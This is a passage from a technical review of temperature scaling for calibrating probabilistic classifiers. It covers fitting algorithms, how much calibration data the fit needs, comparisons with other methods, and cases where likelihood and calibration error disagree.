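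*Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues, 2026) studies a two-class setting in which a service hides its probabilities and the user can learn only whether each one exceeds a threshold. Drawing the threshold at random for each example gives an unbiased estimate of the NLL at any fixed $\beta$. On a finite sample, however, this estimate falls to 0 as $\beta$ approaches 0, while the true loss tends to its two-class ceiling, $\ln 2$. Minimising the estimate directly could therefore send the temperature to infinity, however good the classifier.

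### The algorithm and the solvers

Because the slope rises steadily with $\beta$, finding the minimum amounts to finding where the slope changes sign. Berta and colleagues do this by bisection on $\ln\beta$:

1. Run the frozen classifier once on each calibration input, and store the logits and the true classes.
2. Compute the average true-class logit. It does not depend on $\beta$, so one calculation is enough.
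3. Start with the interval from −16 to 16 for $\ln \beta$.
4. Take the midpoint, compute the tempered probabilities there, and subtract the average true-class logit from the average expected logit.
5. If the difference is positive, keep the lower half of the interval. If it is negative, keep the upper half.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until there have been 30 halvings, then set $T = 1/\beta$.
7. Check that the NLL on the calibration set is no higher than it was at $T = 1$.

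The classifier runs only in step 1, which usually takes most of the time. For the example with logits (4, 0, 0), the first seven halvings are:

| Midpoint of ln β | Temperature | Slope | Interval kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.659 | −16 to 0 |
| −8 | 2,981 | −1.865 | −8 to 0 |
| −4 | 54.6 | −1.801 | −4 to 0 |
| −2 | 7.39 | −1.352 | −2 to 0 |
| −1 | 2.72 | −0.459 | −1 to 0 |
| −0.5 | 1.65 | 0.199 | −1 to −0.5 |
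| −0.75 | 2.12 | −0.129 | −0.75 to −0.5 |

The temperature is now between 1.65 and 2.12, and the true value is 1.92. Thirty halvings shrink the interval to a width of about $3 \times 10^{-8}$, which is far more precision than any calibration set can support.

Fitting the temperature on log-probabilities is equivalent to fitting it on logits in exact arithmetic. In finite precision, the softmax saturates for very confident predictions, so one might expect logits to do better. Berta and colleagues compared the two in *CalArena* on image classifiers for which they had both, and fitting on log-probabilities was never significantly worse.

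Other solvers reach the same minimum when they converge. Guo and colleagues report that conjugate gradient, a general method for smooth functions, converges in 10 iterations, or a fraction of a second, and that even a naive line search is faster than the other calibration methods they tried. Their released code uses L-BFGS, which estimates the curvature of the loss from recent slopes, and many later implementations copied that choice.

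Most of the trouble has been with L-BFGS. Berta and colleagues surveyed existing code and found that most of it runs L-BFGS on $T$, where the loss is not convex, and that the choice of step size sometimes led to poor fits. They tested their bisection method on the predictions of boosted decision trees for tabular data. It was faster than the code of Guo and colleagues and three software packages, and its test loss was equal or lower.

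A fit can stop before $T$ reaches the minimum. For example, pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.tscaling* fits $T$ using L-BFGS with a step size of 0.01 and at most 50 iterations. If the loss were exactly quadratic, each iteration would cover about 1% of the remaining distance to the minimum, so 50 iterations would cover only about 40% of the initial distance, and the result would depend heavily on the starting value.

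Users of the code by Guo and colleagues have run into problems of this kind. In *ECE Increasing*, austinmw (2022) applied it to a ten-layer network for handwritten digits. The code returned an "optimal" temperature of 1.229, but the NLL rose from 0.645 to 0.779. A true minimiser cannot raise the NLL, and because the loss has only one local minimum, that minimum must lie below 1.229. The issue list for the same code, at Ecosyste.ms' *gpleiss/temperature_scaling issues and pull requests*, includes a tip to raise the maximum number of iterations and a question about how to keep the temperature positive. Another user complains that the code changes the batch-normalisation parameters of the network, which should stay frozen. Fitting $\ln\beta$ keeps the temperature positive automatically, and using stored logits keeps the network out of the fit.

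The Python library scikit-learn fits the temperature with Brent's method, which needs only values of the loss, not its derivatives. The method fits parabolas through the best points found so far, and when a parabola does badly, it shrinks the search interval by a fixed ratio instead. Temperature scaling was among the highlights of scikit-learn 1.8.

In scikit-learn, temperature scaling can change the predicted classes because of cross-validation. According to the documentation for *CalibratedClassifierCV*, one option splits the data several times, trains a copy of the classifier on each training part, calibrates it on the rest, and averages the probabilities of all the copies. Each temperature preserves the predictions of its own copy, but the average need not agree with a single classifier trained on all the data. *Temperature Scaling in Scikit-Learn*, by the developer who wrote the implementation,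 describes tests in which accuracy changed. The developer suspected rounding errors or a solver bug before finding that cross-validation was the cause. With averaging switched off, the library fits the temperature to cross-validated predictions and trains the final classifier on all the data.

### How much calibration data the fit needs

Fitting one parameter takes little data. By standard likelihood theory, if the tempered probabilities are about right, the standard error of $\beta$ is roughly $1/\sqrt{nV}$, where $V$ is the curvature of the loss at its minimum. In the example, $V$ is $16 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 2.56$. With $n = 50$ calibration examples, accuracies one standard error above and below 80% give temperatures of 1.61 and 2.28. With $n = 5{,}000$, they give 1.89 and 1.96.

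The loss is flat near its minimum, so such errors raise the NLL only slightly. The expected increase is about $1/(2n)$, or 0.01 for 50 examples, while scaling itself lowers the NLL by 0.20. The ECE is more sensitive. A typical error with 50 examples moves the confidence by nearly 6 percentage points, and in this example the ECE rises by the same amount.

Measurements on real networks agree with this. *Auditing Routing Entropy as an Uncertainty Signal in Attention-Residual Transformers* (2026) refitted the temperature of a modified Swin-Tiny, an image network, on random subsets of 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. The ECE was 0.0106 with all 5,000 images and 0.0244 with 250, averaged over five subsets. Having fewer examples hurt temperature scaling the least of the three methods compared. *Parameterized Temperature Scaling for Boosting the Expressive Power in Post-Hoc Uncertainty Calibration* (2021)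 found that the ECE stayed low even with a tenth of the usual validation sets for CIFAR-100 and for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

Calibration sets can be very small in problems on graphs, where the labelled items are nodes in a network, such as papers linked by citations. *Interpretable structural temperature scaling for calibrating graph neural networks and point-cloud segmentation* (2026) proposes a method that varies the temperature from node to node, and tests it with as few as 14 calibration nodes. With a tenth of the usual calibration nodes, the method's NLL was 0.827, against 0.643 for a single temperature, and the gap narrowed as the set grew. The paper recommends a single temperature, or a simple mixture built on one, when there are fewer than about 100 calibration nodes.

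Guo and colleagues used between 872 and 25,000 calibration examples, which is well inside the safe range. The calibration set can also be used to estimate how good the corrected model is. Berta and colleagues chose when to stop training by fitting the temperature and measuring the resulting NLL on the same validation data. This worked as well as five-fold cross-validation with separate data for fitting and measuring, perhaps because there is only one parameter to overfit.

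### Matching confidence to accuracy instead

Equating the average logits is only one way to choose a temperature. Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2023), in *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks*, propose choosing $T$ so that the average confidence on the calibration set equals the accuracy:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_k\, p_{ik}(T) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}(\hat y_i = y_i)$$

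Here $\hat y_i$ is the predicted class, and the right-hand side is the accuracy, which doesn't depend on $T$. As $T$ rises, the average confidence falls from 1 towards $1/K$. Exactly one $T$ therefore solves the equation whenever the accuracy lies strictly between those values, and bisection finds it. If the accuracy is 100%, $T$ again goes to 0, so this method has the same weakness as NLL fitting on small sets.

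With two classes, NLL fitting and expectation consistency differ in how they weight inputs. Let $m_i$ be the gap between the two logits of input $i$, $c_i$ its tempered confidence, and $a_i$ equal to 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 if not. The NLL is lowest at the temperature where $\sum_i m_i (c_i - a_i) = 0$, while expectation consistency requires $\sum_i (c_i - a_i) = 0$. NLL fitting thus gives an input with a logit gap of 6 three times the weight of one with a gap of 2, whereas expectation consistency weights them equally. When all the gaps are the same, as in the worked example, both give the same temperature.

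Clarté and colleagues compared the two on eight image classifiers. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers.

| Data and network | T, NLL | T, consistency | ECE before | ECE, NLL | ECE, consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ResNet-20 | 1.59 | 1.55 | 2.6% | 1.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 1.37 | 1.38 | 5.3% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-56 | 1.42 | 1.43 | 6.0% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
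| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121 | 1.78 | 1.86 | 7.9% | 3.0% | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 1.44 | 1.44 | 10.2% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-56 | 1.73 | 1.79 | 14% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-19 | 2.14 | 2.28 | 19.9% | 5.3% | 4.8% |
| CIFAR-100, RepVGG-A2 | 1.07 | 1.16 | 5.3% | 4.6% | 4.4% |

Expectation consistency has the lower ECE six times and ties twice, but the ECE differences are at most half a percentage point, and the Brier scores differ by at most 0.3 points. For the DenseNet, neither temperature is close to the one with the lowest ECE. Clarté and colleagues don't regard this as a fault, because the ECE is not a proper score.

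Larger differences appeared in synthetic data, where Clarté and colleagues knew the true probabilities. They trained logistic regression, a linear two-class model, on random inputs whose labels followed one of three rules. When the true probability was a logistic function of the inputs, as the model assumes, the ECE was only about 0.01 percentage points higher after NLL fitting than after expectation consistency. When it was a step function, the two temperatures differed by around 30% with 20 training examples per input dimension. Expectation consistency had the lower ECE in every synthetic setting. In one, it chose $T = 1.35$ and reduced the ECE from 2.1% to 1.0%, while NLL fitting chose $T = 1.24$ and reduced it to 1.2%.

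Their explanation is that minimising NLL amounts to assuming that the labels come from a softmax of the scaled logits. When that assumption is badly wrong, the temperature that fits the labels best may not be the one that makes confidence match accuracy. They could not explain why the two methods agree so closely on real networks. Because the methods agree, the choice between them matters less in practice than whether the solver has converged.

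## Why one temperature is often enough for image classifiers

Guo and colleagues tested temperature scaling on 19 dataset-network combinations, 15 of them image classifiers. In 14 of the 15, a single temperature removed more than half of the measured calibration error, and it usually did better than methods with hundreds or thousands of parameters. The common explanation is that training makes the logits too large by roughly the same factor everywhere, so dividing them all by one temperature corrects them. Much of the later evidence fits this explanation, but some newer models don't, and there is no general theoretical reason to expect the factor to be uniform.

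### The 2017 experiments

Guo and colleagues divided each dataset into training, calibration and test sets:

| Data | Classes | Training | Calibration | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (each) | 10, 100 | 45,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 1.3 million | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| Birds | 200 | 5,994 | 2,897 | 2,897 |
| Cars | 196 | 8,041 | 4,020 | 4,020 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 10 | 598,388 | 6,000 | 26,032 |
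| 20 News (articles) | 20 | 9,034 | 2,259 | 7,528 |
| Reuters (articles) | 8 | 4,388 | 1,097 | 2,189 |
| Movie reviews | 2 | 6,920 | 872 | 1,821 |

"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" also used a five-class version of the movie reviews. Most of its image networks were deep convolutional networks of the time, such as ResNets and DenseNets, with 32 to 161 layers. For comparison, it included LeNet, a much older five-layer network. For Birds and Cars, it fine-tuned a ResNet already trained on ImageNet, meaning the network was trained further on the new images.

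*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* compares temperature scaling with binning methods and with linear corrections of the logits. Binning methods, such as histogram binning, sort the predicted probabilities for a class into bins and replace each one with the observed frequency of that class in its bin. The linear corrections are vector scaling, which gives every class its own multiplier and added constant, and matrix scaling, which lets every new logit depend on all the old ones. The table shows the test error and 15-bin ECE, in percent, for nine of the paper's 19 pairs of dataset and model.

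| Data, network | Test error | ECE before | Temperature | Histogram binning | Vector | Matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 6.21 | 4.60 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 27.83 | 16.53 | 1.26 | 2.66 | 1.32 | 25.49 |
| CIFAR-100, LeNet-5 | 44.92 | 4.85 | 2.02 | 6.48 | 2.09 | 13.24 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 22.31 | 5.48 | 1.86 | 4.36 | 2.23 | did not converge |
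| Birds, ResNet-50 | 22.54 | 9.19 | 1.85 | 4.34 | 3.00 | 21.13 |
| Cars, ResNet-50 | 14.28 | 4.30 | 2.35 | 1.74 | 2.37 | 10.50 |
| SVHN, ResNet-152 | 1.98 | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| 20 News, averaging network | 20.06 | 8.02 | 4.11 | 3.60 | 4.61 | 9.10 |
| Reuters, averaging network | 2.97 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 1.75 | 0.66 | 1.58 |

The largest gain was on CIFAR-100, where one temperature cut the 110-layer ResNet's ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%. Temperature scaling had the lowest ECE in 10 of the 15 image cases, so Guo and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they write that it outperforms all the other methods on images. In the other five cases, another method was ahead by between 0.03 and 0.61 percentage points. Most of those differences are too small to mean much, given how much the ECE depends on bins and sample size.

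The ECE also makes the binning methods look better than they are, because it doesn't measure the harm they do to predictions. On ImageNet, histogram binning lowered the ECE of the ResNet-152 from 5.48% to 4.36% but raised its test error from 22.3% to 48.1% and its NLL from 0.90 to 1.45. Temperature scaling lowered the NLL to 0.87 without changing the error, and it lowered the NLL in all 19 cases.

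Reuters is the only dataset on which temperature scaling raised the ECE, from 0.85% to 0.91%. The test set has 2,189 documents, so each accounts for about 0.05 points, and the increase is equivalent to little more than one document. The NLL still fell slightly, from 0.102 to 0.099. Guo and colleagues point out that the network was already well calibrated, and that the data split or the choice of bins may have affected the result. The measurement was too coarse to detect the small correction that was needed.

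### How training makes the logits too large

Training keeps raising a network's confidence even after it classifies every training image correctly. To see the effect on new images, take the earlier example with logits $(4, 0, 0)$ and replace the 4 with a gap $g$ that grows during training. Suppose the top class is right for all training images but only 80% of new ones. The training NLL is then $\ln(1 + 2e^{-g})$, and the test NLL is $0.2g$ higher, because the loss is $g$ higher on each misclassified image.

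| Gap $g$ | Confidence | Training NLL | Test NLL | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.08 | 0.800 | 0.223 | 0.639 | 80% |
| 4 | 0.965 | 0.036 | 0.836 | 80% |
| 8 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 1.601 | 80% |

The training loss keeps falling as $g$ increases, but the test loss is lowest at $g = 2.08$, where confidence equals accuracy, and rises steadily after that. If training stops at $g = 8$, a temperature of 8/2.08, or about 3.85, returns the test loss to its minimum, because only $g$ has changed.

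Real networks do something similar. Guo and colleagues trained a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 with stochastic depth, which skips random layers during training. They cut the learning rate tenfold at epochs 250 and 375 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). At epoch 250 the test error and the test NLL both dropped sharply. The NLL then rose for the rest of training, while the test error fell from 29% to 27%. So the network was still getting better at telling classes apart while its probabilities got worse. Scaling recovers the benefit of that extra learning. With this architecture, one temperature reduced the final test NLL from 1.116 to 0.861.

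The settings associated with worse calibration fit the same explanation. On CIFAR-100, deeper and wider ResNets had lower test error but higher ECE. Increasing weight decay, a penalty on large weights, kept improving calibration well past the point of best accuracy, as we would expect if the penalty keeps the logits small. Networks with batch normalisation, which standardises the signals inside a network, also had higher ECE. Guo and colleagues say they cannot claim that any of these relationships is causal.

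*The Calibration Generalization Gap* (2022) defines the gap in its title as the difference between a network's calibration error on its training data and on new data. The paper argues that networks are usually well calibrated on their training data, and that this gap is no larger than the gap between training and test error. In the toy example, near-total confidence is appropriate on the training images, where accuracy is 100%, and is too high on new images only because accuracy drops there. A network that performs about equally well on training data and new data should need little correction.

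Overfitting probably doesn't fully explain overconfidence. Mattei and Loureiro note that large networks can fit their training data perfectly without losing accuracy on new data, which researchers call benign overfitting. They also cite results on logistic regression with very many inputs, where adding parameters does not make calibration steadily worse. More capacity meant more overconfidence in the ResNets of 2017, but this doesn't hold for all models.

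### Evidence that the error is mostly one of scale

If logits are too large by a common factor, a more flexible correction should find that same factor for every class. Guo and colleagues fitted vector scaling, which has 200 parameters on CIFAR-100 and can scale each class differently. The fitted multipliers were nearly constant across classes, and vector scaling gave an ECE of 1.32%, compared with 1.26% for a single temperature. Guo and colleagues concluded that miscalibration is "intrinsically low dimensional".

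Nearly constant multipliers in vector scaling are good evidence against large differences between classes. They are weaker evidence against other kinds of error, because vector scaling applies the same multipliers to every input and can't change the form of the relation between logits and probabilities. A network that was too confident on blurred photographs and not confident enough on sharp ones could still produce nearly constant multipliers.

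A stronger check is to ask how much better a much more flexible correction can do. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration*, fitted a matrix correction with penalties that shrink it towards a single temperature when data are scarce. They applied it to stored logits from networks much like those of 2017. The reductions in test NLL were:

| Data, network | One temperature | Structured matrix scaling | Share from one temperature |
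|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 0.149 | 0.155 | 96% |
| CIFAR-10, LeNet-5 | 0.023 | 0.080 | 29% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 0.602 | 0.608 | 99% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 with stochastic depth | 0.410 | 0.437 | 94% |
| CIFAR-100, LeNet-5 | 0.134 | 0.273 | 49% |

For all eight deep networks on the two CIFAR sets, one temperature achieved between 94% and 99% of the gain from a matrix correction. On ImageNet it achieved about 95% of the gain from a penalised version of vector scaling. The exception is LeNet, for which one temperature achieved at most half of the gain. LeNet gets 45% of CIFAR-100 wrong and is probably too small to fit its training set, so it never reaches the point where enlarging the logits is the easiest way to lower the loss. These shares are upper limits, because a better correction might remove errors that the matrix left.

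*LiST* (2026) studies networks with a fixed Lipschitz constant, a bound on how fast the logits can change as the input changes. Dividing the logits by $T$ also divides this bound by $T$, so the temperature and the bound act as interchangeable scaling factors. The paper compares separate networks trained with different bounds to a single network with a bound of 1 whose logits were rescaled after training. The ECE followed the same pattern in both cases, with underconfidence at small scales and overconfidence at large ones.

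A single temperature also works well because estimating one parameter adds little error. Fitting $p$ parameters on $n$ calibration images raises the expected NLL on new images by roughly $p/(2n)$, compared with the best possible parameter values. With 5,000 calibration images, that is 0.0001 for a temperature and 0.02 for the 200 parameters of vector scaling on CIFAR-100. Matrix scaling has 10,100 parameters there, about two per calibration image, which is too many for the approximation to hold. On the ResNet-110, it gave an ECE of 25.49%, worse than no correction, and raised the test error from 27.8% to 38.8%. On ImageNet it would need about a million parameters. Penalties can control this overfitting, and in Berta and colleagues' *CalArena* benchmark, structured matrix scaling leads on image tasks while ordinary matrix scaling barely improves on one temperature.

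So temperature scaling beat the more general methods in 2017 partly because the calibration error was simple, which the comparison with vector scaling supports, and partly because those methods were badly fitted. The failure of matrix scaling is evidence only of the bad fitting.

### Refine first, then calibrate

If one temperature can correct the scale of the logits after training, there is little reason to protect that scale during training. *Rethinking Early Stopping*, by Berta and colleagues, bases a training recipe on this idea. The usual practice is to stop at the epoch with the lowest validation loss. That loss consists of calibration error and refinement error, which don't reach their minimums at the same time. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, refinement error kept falling after the total loss had started to rise, so the usual stopping point minimized neither error.

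Their alternative is to stop training when the loss after temperature scaling, which they use to estimate the refinement error, is lowest. This requires refitting the temperature after every epoch. Accuracy would be a simpler criterion, but it only measures how many answers are right.

They tested the recipe with a ResNet-18 and a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, training each for 300 epochs and repeating every run ten times. Temperature scaling after the usual stopping point lowered the test NLL considerably. Stopping on the rescaled loss lowered it further, and more consistently than stopping on accuracy did. On 196 tabular datasets, the recipe helped in most cases with at least 10,000 examples, but the results were noisier on small or easy datasets. The size of the effect also depended on the learning-rate schedule and the strength of regularisation, so these results suggest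 only that the two minima often differ.

The same reasoning applies to training methods that try to keep confidence down from the start, such as label smoothing, which replaces the target of 1 for the true class with something lower. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, trained versions of EfficientNet-B4 on ImageNet with different amounts of smoothing. Some smoothing gave the lowest ECE without rescaling, but after temperature scaling the network trained with no smoothing was the best calibrated. For calibration, they recommend training without smoothing and fitting a temperature afterwards. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks and likewise concluded that special training losses are unnecessary when a post-hoc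 correction follows.

### Newer image models

Minderer and colleagues compared 180 models from 16 families in 2021 and showed that calibration does not generally worsen as accuracy improves, although the overconfident networks of 2017 had suggested that it did. Vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, and MLP-Mixer, another design without convolutions, were among both the most accurate and the best calibrated models on ImageNet. CLIP was also well calibrated for its accuracy. It learns to match images with text and can classify a photograph by comparing it with the names of the classes, without training on those classes (zero-shot classification).

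Minderer and colleagues then fitted a temperature for each model on 10,000 ImageNet images and compared the models again on the other 40,000. This removed the part of the error that came from average over- or underconfidence. The differences between model families became clearer, and vision transformers still had lower ECE than ResNets of similar accuracy. The remaining error, which no temperature can remove, therefore depends on the architecture. The amount of pretraining data had little effect. For one ResNet-based model, the ECE after scaling was 1.85%, 1.82% and 1.85% with 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million pretraining images.

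More recent models are often underconfident instead. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, tested six architectures on ImageNet and found that the three newest, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, were underconfident. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 9.4%, far worse than the 3.8% of an older vision transformer with 81.8% accuracy. Fitting one temperature to each model reduced the ECE to 1.6% for ConvNeXt and 2.1% for the older transformer. An underconfident model's logits are too small, so its fitted temperature is below 1, but a common factor still accounted for most of ConvNeXt's calibration error.

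Label smoothing can make logits too small, which overfitting cannot explain. With ten classes and 10% smoothing, the target for the true class is 0.91, so a network that fits its training data perfectly will give 91% confidence. If it gives the same confidence on new images and is right on 95% of them, it is underconfident by four points. The only strongly underconfident family in the 2021 comparison was also the only one trained with label smoothing. Hekler and colleagues did not isolate the cause of underconfidence in ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, but list architecture, pretraining data, augmentation and regularisation as possible causes.

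Temperature scaling had almost no effect on the Swin Transformer, a vision transformer that attends to local windows of the image and a clear exception in their results. On ImageNet, two methods that adjust confidence more flexibly, splines and a form of isotonic regression that preserves accuracy, gave lower ECE than temperature scaling for every architecture. The ranking reversed on four sets of medical images, where temperature scaling and a close variant were the most reliable methods, although on three of them no method helped as much as it had on ImageNet. Small calibration sets might explain this for the 780 breast ultrasound images, but less plausibly for the 109,309 retinal scans.

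Many image classifiers are now made by fine-tuning a foundation model, a large network pretrained on broad data. Roschewitz and colleagues found that classifiers fine-tuned from CLIP, DINOv2 and similar models were consistently better calibrated than those trained from scratch, regardless of which correction was applied afterwards. This partly fits the overfitting account, since a network trained on most of its data only once has little opportunity to memorise examples and inflate its logits on them. Berta and colleagues warn that fine-tuning makes many passes over a small dataset and can bring the problem back.

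Adaptation methods that need less computation can also raise accuracy while worsening calibration, and rescaling the logits does not always correct the resulting error. Test-time prompt tuning adjusts the text that CLIP compares with each test image, without using labels. *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* (2026) measured its effect on four altered or unusual versions of ImageNet. The average accuracy rose from 57.2% to 59.8%, but the ECE rose from 4.97% to 12.09%. A temperature fitted on other data reduced the ECE to 6.74%, still above the level before tuning. Another adaptation method reached 63.2% accuracy, but its ECE was 28.5%.

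*Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that ordinary prompt tuning, which learns the prompt from labelled examples, left the model underconfident on the classes it had been tuned on and overconfident on new ones. The first group needs a temperature below 1 and the second a temperature above 1, so a single temperature that improves calibration on one group worsens it on the other.

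### When a single rescaling is exact

There is one simple model in which temperature scaling is the perfect correction. Take two equally common classes, and let $s$ be the difference between their logits, so that the classifier gives the first class a probability of $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. Suppose that $s$ follows a normal distribution with variance $v$ in both classes, with mean $m$ for inputs of the first class and $-m$ for the second. By Bayes' theorem, the log-odds of the first class are the logarithm of the ratio of the two densities:

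$$\frac{(s+m)^2 - (s-m)^2}{2v} = \frac{2m}{v}\, s$$

The true probability is therefore $\sigma(2ms/v)$, which is the probability the classifier gives at temperature $T = v/(2m)$. With $m = 4$ and $v = 16$, for example, the classifier is right 84% of the time and $T = 2$ calibrates it fully. Berta and colleagues prove in *Rethinking Early Stopping* that this holds for any linear classifier that does better than chance when the inputs follow two such normal distributions. The direction of the classifier's weight vector determines how well it separates the classes, and the length determines its confidence. Training does not guarantee that the length matches how well the direction separates the classes, and temperature scaling adjusts only the length.

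The result is fragile. If one class is more common than the other, or the two means are not symmetric around zero, the log-odds gain a constant that no temperature can supply. If the variances differ, say $v_1$ and $v_2$, the log-odds also gain a term $\tfrac12(1/v_2 - 1/v_1)s^2$. Keep the means at 4 and −4, and let the variances be 16 and 4. The log-odds are then

$$0.094\, s^2 + 1.25\, s + 0.81.$$

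At $s = 0$ the true probability of the first class is 0.69, but temperature scaling gives 0.5 at every temperature. Below about $s = -6.7$, the true probability of the first class rises as $s$ falls, which no increasing function of $s$ can reproduce. It rises because the second class has the narrower spread and seldom produces such extreme scores.

With more than two classes, rescaling alone is the ideal correction under even narrower conditions. Berta and colleagues show in *Structured Matrix Scaling* that if the inputs in each class are normally distributed and all classes share a covariance matrix, the ideal correction for a linear classifier is matrix scaling, which multiplies the logits by a full matrix and adds a constant for each class. If the covariances differ, the correction is quadratic in the logits and has $K^3 + K^2 + K$ parameters for $K$ classes, or 1,110 for ten classes and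 more than a million for a hundred.

Real logits are not normally distributed, and other distributions can lead to the same linear formulas, so these derivations don't predict what an image network will need. But they leave no general reason to expect a single temperature to be enough. Overfitting can explain why logits become too large, and the small number of parameters explains why the fit is stable, but it is still an open question why a network with 100 or 1,000 logits so often needs nearly the same factor for all of them.

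## Why likelihood can improve while calibration error gets worse

Fitting a temperature can't raise the NLL on the calibration set, but it can raise the ECE. The fit returns the one temperature with the lowest average NLL. If some inputs need a higher temperature and others a lower one, that temperature is a compromise, and it can leave confidence further from accuracy, on average, than before scaling.

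### Two groups that need opposite corrections

Suppose a three-class model receives two equally common groups of inputs, and its errors in each group are split evenly between the other two classes. Group A always gets the logits (2, 0, 0), so its confidence is 0.787, and the model is right on 90% of it. Group B always gets (6, 0, 0), so its confidence is 0.995, but the model is right on only 80% of it. The model is underconfident on A and overconfident on B. The fitted temperature would be $T = 2/\ln 18 \approx 0.69$ on A alone and $T = 6/\ln 8 \approx 2.89$ on B alone.

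If $c_A$ and $c_B$ are the confidences after scaling, the pooled NLL is lowest when

$$2\,(c_A - 0.90) + 6\,(c_B - 0.80) = 0.$$

The solution is $T \approx 2.01$, with $c_A = 0.575$ and $c_B = 0.908$. A's confidence is now 0.325 too low and B's is 0.108 too high. Those errors balance because B's logit gap, and so its weight in the fit, is three times as large. The table compares this temperature with three others:

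| Temperature | Reason for choosing it | Confidence on A | Confidence on B | Average gap | Brier score | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | lowest average gap | 0.900 | 0.9997 | 0.100 | 0.292 | 1.06 |
| 1 | no scaling | 0.787 | 0.995 | 0.154 | 0.301 | 0.82 |
| 1.24 | average confidence equals accuracy | 0.716 | 0.985 | 0.185 | 0.314 | 0.74 |
| 2.01 | lowest NLL | 0.575 | 0.908 | 0.217 | 0.351 | 0.67 |

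The average gap equals the 15-bin ECE here because the two groups fall in different bins. With each row down the table, the NLL improves while the gap and the Brier score get worse. The third row uses the rule of Clarté and colleagues, which also increases the gap, but by less than the NLL fit does.

The NLL improves because group B's NLL falls from 1.20 to 0.69, while A's rises from 0.44 to 0.65. At a confidence of 0.995, the other two classes each have a probability of about 0.0025, yet each occurs 10% of the time, 40 times as often. The logarithm penalizes such near-certain mistakes heavily, whereas the ECE gives a gap of 0.195 the same weight at any confidence. *On Calibration of Mixup Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) points out that even a single wrong prediction made with confidence 1 makes the NLL infinite but hardly changes the ECE.

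Calibration therefore got worse only by some measures. If the model predicted each group's true class frequencies, the NLL would be 0.52, which is the refinement error. The rest of the NLL is calibration error as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the fit cuts it from 0.31 to 0.16. The Brier score also gets worse, and it is a proper score, so the conflict can't be explained just by the ECE not being one.

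Which measure matters depends on how someone uses the probabilities. For a user who bets at the model's odds, the NLL is the natural measure, and the fitted temperature is a large improvement. The same temperature harms a system that sends every prediction with confidence below 0.7 to a human reviewer. That system would now send all of group A for review and none of group B, although the model is right more often on A.

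*MT-CC* (2026) reports a similar pattern in class-incremental learning, where a network learns new classes in stages. The temperature that minimized NLL was higher for predictions with a large margin, as it is for group B. In a comparison network trained without stages, the best temperature was nearly the same at every margin, so a single temperature would work nearly as well as separate ones.

### Cases on real networks

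Patel, Beluch and colleagues (2019), in *On-manifold Adversarial Data Augmentation Improves Uncertainty Calibration*, trained image classifiers on additional, deliberately ambiguous images and found that temperature scaling sometimes made calibration worse when it was already good. For a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100, the validation NLL was lowest at $T = 0.952$, but the calibration error was lower at $T = 1$ than at that temperature on both the validation and the test images. They measured calibration error with bins that hold equal numbers of predictions and saw similar behaviour with the ECE. The example shows that NLL and calibration error can reach their minima at different temperatures, though they fitted the temperature on just 1,000 images. The harm was probably small, because a temperature so close to 1 changes confidences only slightly.

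Joy, Pinto and colleagues (2022), in *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration*, report a larger increase in ECE. They trained a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with the Brier score as its loss instead of the NLL. Temperature scaling raised its ECE from 0.92% to 1.88%, averaged over several training runs that varied by only about 0.2 points. With equal-count bins the increase was smaller, from 1.50% to 1.94%. The network was already well calibrated, so there was little to gain. It was the only one of their 18 combinations of data, network and training method for which scaling raised the ECE.

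According to the caption of their reliability plots, they chose the temperature by minimising ECE on held-out data. If they did the same throughout, NLL had no part in the increase in ECE, and the common reading of this result as a conflict between NLL and ECE may be wrong. ECE more likely rose because the temperature with the lowest ECE on the held-out images was not the best one for the test images.

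In *Taking a Step Back with KCal* (2022), temperature scaling raised classwise ECE from 8.01% to 8.94% on a set of brain recordings. But the result after scaling varied by 0.86 points, so the increase is about as large as the noise.

On most image classifiers, fitting by likelihood and fitting by calibration error give similar temperatures. Dabah and Tirer tried both and obtained similar values, and their results changed only slightly. The two criteria conflict seriously only when there are groups like A and B, with different logits and opposite calibration errors, but the networks for which people usually recommend temperature scaling tend to be overconfident nearly everywhere.

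### Fitting the temperature to the ECE

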